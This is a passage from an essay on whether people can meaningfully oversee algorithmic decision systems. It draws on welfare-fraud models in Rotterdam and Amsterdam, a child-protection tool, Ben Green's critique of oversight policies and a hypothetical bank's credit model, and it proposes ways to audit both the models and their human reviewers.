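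This is the best evidence that human review can improve on a model, and the improvement apparently didn't depend on explaining individual scores. The workers had contributed to the model's design, knew which information it included, and had a source of information it lacked. A loan officer who sees only the model's 300 features has no extra information unless the bank lets her telephone Ana or ask for documents.

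People can also notice bad inputs this way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-protection tool sometimes showed staff wrong scores because a technical fault caused some of its inputs to be miscalculated. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they could compare the scores with the call and the family's records.

This ability may depend on experience gained without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced call workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before they had the tool. The study doesn't establish which group decided better. But if a bank's experienced officers retire, their replacements may never learn to recognize a doubtful application without a score.

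### Checks that don't require reading the model

The bank can look for errors with methods that work equally well for three features and 300. The simplest is to compare outcomes between groups, as Amsterdam did. Reviewers need the model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group for this, but they don't have to see how the model works inside.

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which refusals were mistakes. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay. Rotterdam's random checks served a similar purpose, because without them the city wouldn't have known that 21% was the rate to beat.

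Groups also become small quickly when characteristics are combined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could be fair to women and to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so the pilot's 1,600 applicants would average 50 per group. If the model wrongly flagged eight people in one group and twelve in another, nobody could tell whether the difference was real.

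An auditor with full access can go further, because she can create as many artificial applicants as she likes. But 315 features form 49,455 pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. Braun and colleagues chose which combinations to test partly by interviewing people whom the city had investigated. Some of their artificial people may have been unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a small child. Because they had tested the model on its training data, they repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

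Few organisations will share as much as Rotterdam did. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. This protects applicants' privacy, but the journalists have to place some trust in the city. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Outsiders with the raw data might have been able to explain why.

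Another option is to send unusual cases to people. In the apartment experiments, a warning about an odd layout helped people correct the model. Rotterdam had so few examples of people under 27 that it could have excluded them from automatic scoring. But with many features, nearly everyone is unusual in some way. If 1% of people have a rare value on each of 300 independent features, 95% of people have at least one. The bank would need to choose a few characteristics on which it knows it has little data, such as self-employment or a recent move from abroad.

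A language model could also read the long explanation for the officer. It could compare all 300 values with Ana's documents in seconds, or search an auditor's table of weights for features that might stand in for ethnicity. If it quotes the value and the document for each problem it finds, the officer can verify the problem by looking at just those two places. That check would also catch the kind of reversed direction that phi-2 produced in Pratama and Tseng's credit model.

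The errors it overlooks are harder to check. If it reports three suspicious values, the officer can check those three, but she would save no time if she also checked the other 297. The bank could estimate how much it misses by planting known errors in old files. If it finds 95 of 100 planted errors, it probably catches more than a tired loan officer would, though real errors may be subtler than planted ones. The bank would also have to make sure that it reads the values the model received, because a summary of the application would hide the errors.

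### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies still make the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt flawed systems and can blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong.

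Rotterdam fits this description. The city said that staff always made the final decision, which was true of decisions about benefits but did not protect people from needless investigations. Staff also could not tell that a kind remark had been recorded as a 1.

Workers in Grimon and Mills' trial improved on the model, so Green's first objection is too strong if it means that oversight never works. The workers had independent information and knew what the score left out, and a policy could require reviewers to have both.

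Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, also points out that stopping the model meant choosing to return to a biased human process. If the bank gave up its model because officers can't oversee it, the same officers would decide alone, possibly without anyone testing them for bias. This is a good argument for testing people as strictly as models, but it doesn't solve the problem that officers can't oversee the model.

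Green doesn't propose removing human reviewers either. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Amsterdam did much of this: it tested the model in advance, consulted the people affected and stopped when the results were bad. But it went ahead over the objections of the welfare recipients' council, and told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. It also tested the model's decisions much more thoroughly than its reviewers' ability to correct them.

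The bank could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by taking 200 old applications with known outcomes, putting a serious error into half of them, and mixing them into its officers' normal work without letting any result reach a customer. Some officers would see only the score and the case file, others would also see the list of inputs, and a third group would get a full explanation. The bank would then count how many errors each group caught and how many correct decisions it wrongly overturned.
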